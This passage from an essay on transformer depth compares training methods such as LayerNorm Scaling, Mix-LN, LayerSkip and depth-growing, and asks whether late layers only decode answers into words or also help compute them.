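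This seems to reflect something the model learned. The variance at the last layer fell from about 175 to 25, so the stream there is 2.6 times shorter, but the formula makes that layer's input 3.5 times smaller. If the layer's output had shrunk in proportion to its input, it would have contributed a smaller share of the stream than before.

The effect doesn't appear in longer training runs. *Do Depth-Grown Models Overcome the Curse of Depth?* describes a 24-layer model with 1.7 billion weights, trained on 400 billion tokens. LayerNorm Scaling barely changed its loss, which was 1.97 with the scaling and 1.96 without it. The paper also repeats a test from Csordás and colleagues that skips a layer only at earlier positions. With LayerNorm Scaling, skipping a late layer affected later positions less than in the ordinary model, and tuned-lens predictions came close to the final ones at an earlier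 depth. A model with 360 million weights gave similar results.

The study suggests that LayerNorm Scaling helps less as models get larger, but Sun and colleagues found an improvement at 7 billion weights. Training length may matter more than size, since their 7-billion model was trained on about 3 tokens per weight and the 1.7-billion model on about 235. The method is meant to make depth useful, but in *LayerRoPE*, models that used it got worse beyond 96 layers.

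### Mixing the two designs

Li and colleagues' method, Mix-LN, uses post-normalisation in the first quarter of the layers and pre-normalisation in the rest. It lowered perplexity from 26.8 to 26.1 in a model with 130 million weights and from 18.7 to 18.2 in one with 1 billion. In the smaller model, removing deep layers again did more harm than in the ordinary version.

Mix-LN's direct effect on the stream should be modest. In a 24-layer network, post-normalisation in the first six layers keeps the stream at length 1 until layer 7. If every later layer adds a vector of length 1 at right angles to the stream, the last layer's output is 24% as long as the stream, compared with 21% in the ordinary design. If late layers matter much more under Mix-LN, most of the change must come from how they train.

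Li and colleagues use the gradient, which determines how training adjusts each weight, to explain why some layers contribute less. Early in training, the gradient is weak in the late layers of a pre-normalised model and in the early layers of a post-normalised one. Their method, Mix-LN, evens out the gradient across layers.

Post-normalisation also makes training less stable. In a model with 7 billion weights, Li and colleagues had to restrict it to 2 of the 32 layers, and they completed only 13,000 training steps. When Sun and colleagues trained a 1-billion-weight Mix-LN model on 8.9 billion tokens instead of 5 billion, it failed to converge.

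### More routes back to the early layers

Ahmad, Cao and Yun (2026), in *CascadeFormer*, argue that the size of the gradient is a symptom, and that what matters is how many routes it takes. The gradient starts at the output and travels down the network. It reaches a layer directly along the residual stream and also through each of the layers above. For layer l in a stack of N, they count

(N − l) + 2

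contributions, including one for the direct route and one for the output stage. The first layer of a 16-layer model has 17 and the last has 2. Ahmad and colleagues call this gradient fan-in asymmetry. They propose that late layers learn less because their gradient combines fewer routes and so contains less varied information.

In a 16-layer model with about 1.2 billion weights, removing layers that had larger gradients during training tended to harm performance more, with a rank correlation of 0.62. This correlation would probably appear whichever explanation is correct, because a layer's weights get a large gradient when changing them affects the loss.

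Ahmad and colleagues then rescaled the gradients to be the same size in every layer. This reduced the late layers' contribution, so they conclude that gradient size isn't the cause. But they used AdamW, an optimiser that already divides each weight's gradient by its recent typical size. Multiplying all of a layer's gradients by a constant therefore hardly changes how the layer learns, so the test is weak evidence about whether gradient size matters.

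Another experiment increased the number of routes by running the last four layers of an 8-layer model two, three, three and five times in a row during training, with the same weights each time. The last layer's route count rose from 2 to 20, and the four repeated layers became more important than the first four. But removing a layer that runs five times presumably removes five steps of computation, so a fairer test would remove one run at a time.

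The comparison between normalisation methods is a bigger problem for this explanation. A post-normalised network has just as few routes back to its last layer as a pre-normalised one, yet removing its last layers does the most damage. The number of routes may help explain why late layers are weak, but it can't by itself determine which layers matter. Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that they count routes without measuring the quality of what arrives through them.

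Their main practical result is also fairly neutral. A 16-layer model with fewer attention heads in its later layers reached a perplexity of 17.84, the same as a uniform 15-layer model that took about as much computation to train. If late attention heads contributed unusually little, removing some of them should have worked better than removing a whole layer.

### Training middle layers to predict words

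Elhoushi, Shrivastava and colleagues (2024), in *LayerSkip*, wanted late layers to matter less, so that a model could often stop early and save time. They made two changes to training. One is layer dropout, which randomly skips layers. With L layers numbered from 0, the chance of skipping layer l is

p · (2^(l/(L−1)) − 1)

With p = 0.1, the bottom layer always runs, a middle layer is skipped for about 4% of training examples, and the top layer is skipped for 10%. The other change, early-exit loss, applies the model's unembedding to lower layers as well and trains them to predict the next token directly.

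They continued the training of Llama-2-13B in this way on 52 billion tokens, then kept only the first 20 of its 40 layers.

| | Original model | First half of the original | First half after LayerSkip training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity on Wikipedia | 4.0 | 507 | 10.5 |
| MMLU (choosing an option) | 55.2 | 49.2 | 52.9 |
| HellaSwag (choosing an ending) | 60.1 | 35.6 | 46.8 |
| TriviaQA (writing a short answer) | 66.2 | 4.4 | 11.4 |
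| NaturalQuestions (writing a short answer) | 31.5 | 0.6 | 4.4 |

The first half of the original model behaves almost exactly as the decoding hypothesis predicts. It can still pick the right exam answer in most cases where the whole model can, but it can hardly write anything. The new training teaches this half to produce words, and its perplexity falls from 507 to 10.5. If the second half only converted answers into words, the training should also restore most of the first half's ability to write correct answers. But its accuracy on TriviaQA recovers only to 11.4%, while the full model still scores 66.3% after the same training. TriviaQA answers are short, so accumulating errors can't explain much of the gap. The second half probably helps retrieve the facts.

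A defender of the decoding hypothesis could reply that the 20 remaining layers now have to do the conversion as well as their old work, and may lack the capacity for both. On a narrow task, half a network can do both fairly well. Elhoushi and colleagues fine-tuned a 24-layer model to turn spoken-style requests into structured commands, counting only exact matches as correct. With LayerSkip training, the first 12 layers got 79% right, compared with 86% for an ordinary full model and none for a model shortened without that training.

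The result on MMLU doesn't hold for newer models. The first half of Llama-3-8B scored 27.6% on MMLU, barely above guessing, compared with 66.5% for the whole model. Elhoushi and colleagues suspect that longer training is the cause, since Llama 3 was trained on about four times as much text as Llama 2. In a small model, they found that the perplexity read from the middle layer rose sharply during ordinary training, while the perplexity at the last layer fell. Perhaps, as training continues, the late layers do more to convert earlier results into a form the unembedding can read. But the middle layers might instead be doing more intermediate work that needs further computation, and a lens that uses only the unembedding can't distinguish between these explanations.

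After LayerSkip training, removing any single late layer does very little damage. When Ahmad and colleagues removed single layers from a LayerSkip version of Llama with 8 billion weights, nearly all the damage came from the first few. But the late layers are still useful. When the first 8 layers of Llama-2-7B drafted news summaries and the whole model checked them, it accepted 69% of the drafted tokens. Summaries written by the 8 layers alone were nearly worthless, so correcting fewer than a third of the tokens can make a useless text usable.

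### Growing a model from the middle

Growing a model during training can also make late layers matter more, without changing the architecture. MIDAS trains a 4-layer model for a while, then copies a block of four layers near the middle, inserts the copy next to the original and continues training. It repeats this until the model reaches its full depth. LIDAS, a variant introduced in *Do Depth-Grown Models Overcome the Curse of Depth?*, copies layers from the exact middle. Growing a model this way takes about 77% of the usual computation.

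The table compares four versions of the 24-layer model. The last two rows show average accuracy.

| | Ordinary | LayerNorm Scaling | MIDAS | LIDAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | 1.96 | 1.97 | 1.97 | 1.96 |
| Maths word problems | 13.8% | 11.0% | 16.1% | 18.6% |
| Copying words and tracking variables | 34.8% | 44.4% | 40.9% | 47.3% |

On one variable-tracking task, the ordinary model came close to its final accuracy by layer 18, while the grown models kept improving up to the last layer. In the grown models, skipping late layers did more damage and had more effect on later positions. The pattern was less consistent in the smaller, 32-layer models.

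The ordinary and grown models have the same architecture, the same normalisation and almost the same loss, so how much removing late layers harms a model must depend partly on how it was trained. Part of the reason may be that the grown model's top layers were already at the top when it had only eight layers and needed all of them.

The effect on later positions suggests that these late layers do more than decode the next token. This effect and the better scores on maths problems both fit the late-computation account, but the scores alone would be weak evidence, because LayerNorm Scaling improved scores on the simpler reasoning tasks while making the late layers less influential.

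### Testing what the costly layers do

A late layer could still be a decoder even if removing it now harms the model more, because better training might simply produce a decoder that the model can't do without. To find out, an experimenter would have to repeat two earlier tests on such a model: skipping layers only at earlier token positions, and comparing recognition with generation after removing a layer.

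Researchers have already done some of this work. They ran the first test on the grown models, and the result counts against pure decoding. Elhoushi et al. compared recognition with generation, but in models trained to rely less on their late layers. Li et al. and Sun et al. found that changing the normalisation in small models made removing late layers more damaging, but they report the damage only on ARC-Easy, a multiple-choice test.

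Even that is informative, because removing a layer that only puts answers into words shouldn't do much harm when the model has to choose an answer from a list. But these models weren't trained further after the cut, so the harm might come from the mismatch between the layers on either side of it.

Models with 130 million weights are also too weak for most tests of writing. Larger post-normalised models are hard to get, because the ones Li and colleagues trained with 250 million weights or more failed to converge, so grown models are more practical. An experimenter could remove a few late layers from a grown model, heal it briefly and ask for one-token facts, with and without a list of options. If the model could still choose the right fact from the list but no longer write it without one, the late layers would look like a well-trained decoder, though their effect on later positions would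 still need an explanation. If it failed in both formats, the layers were probably helping to work out the answer.
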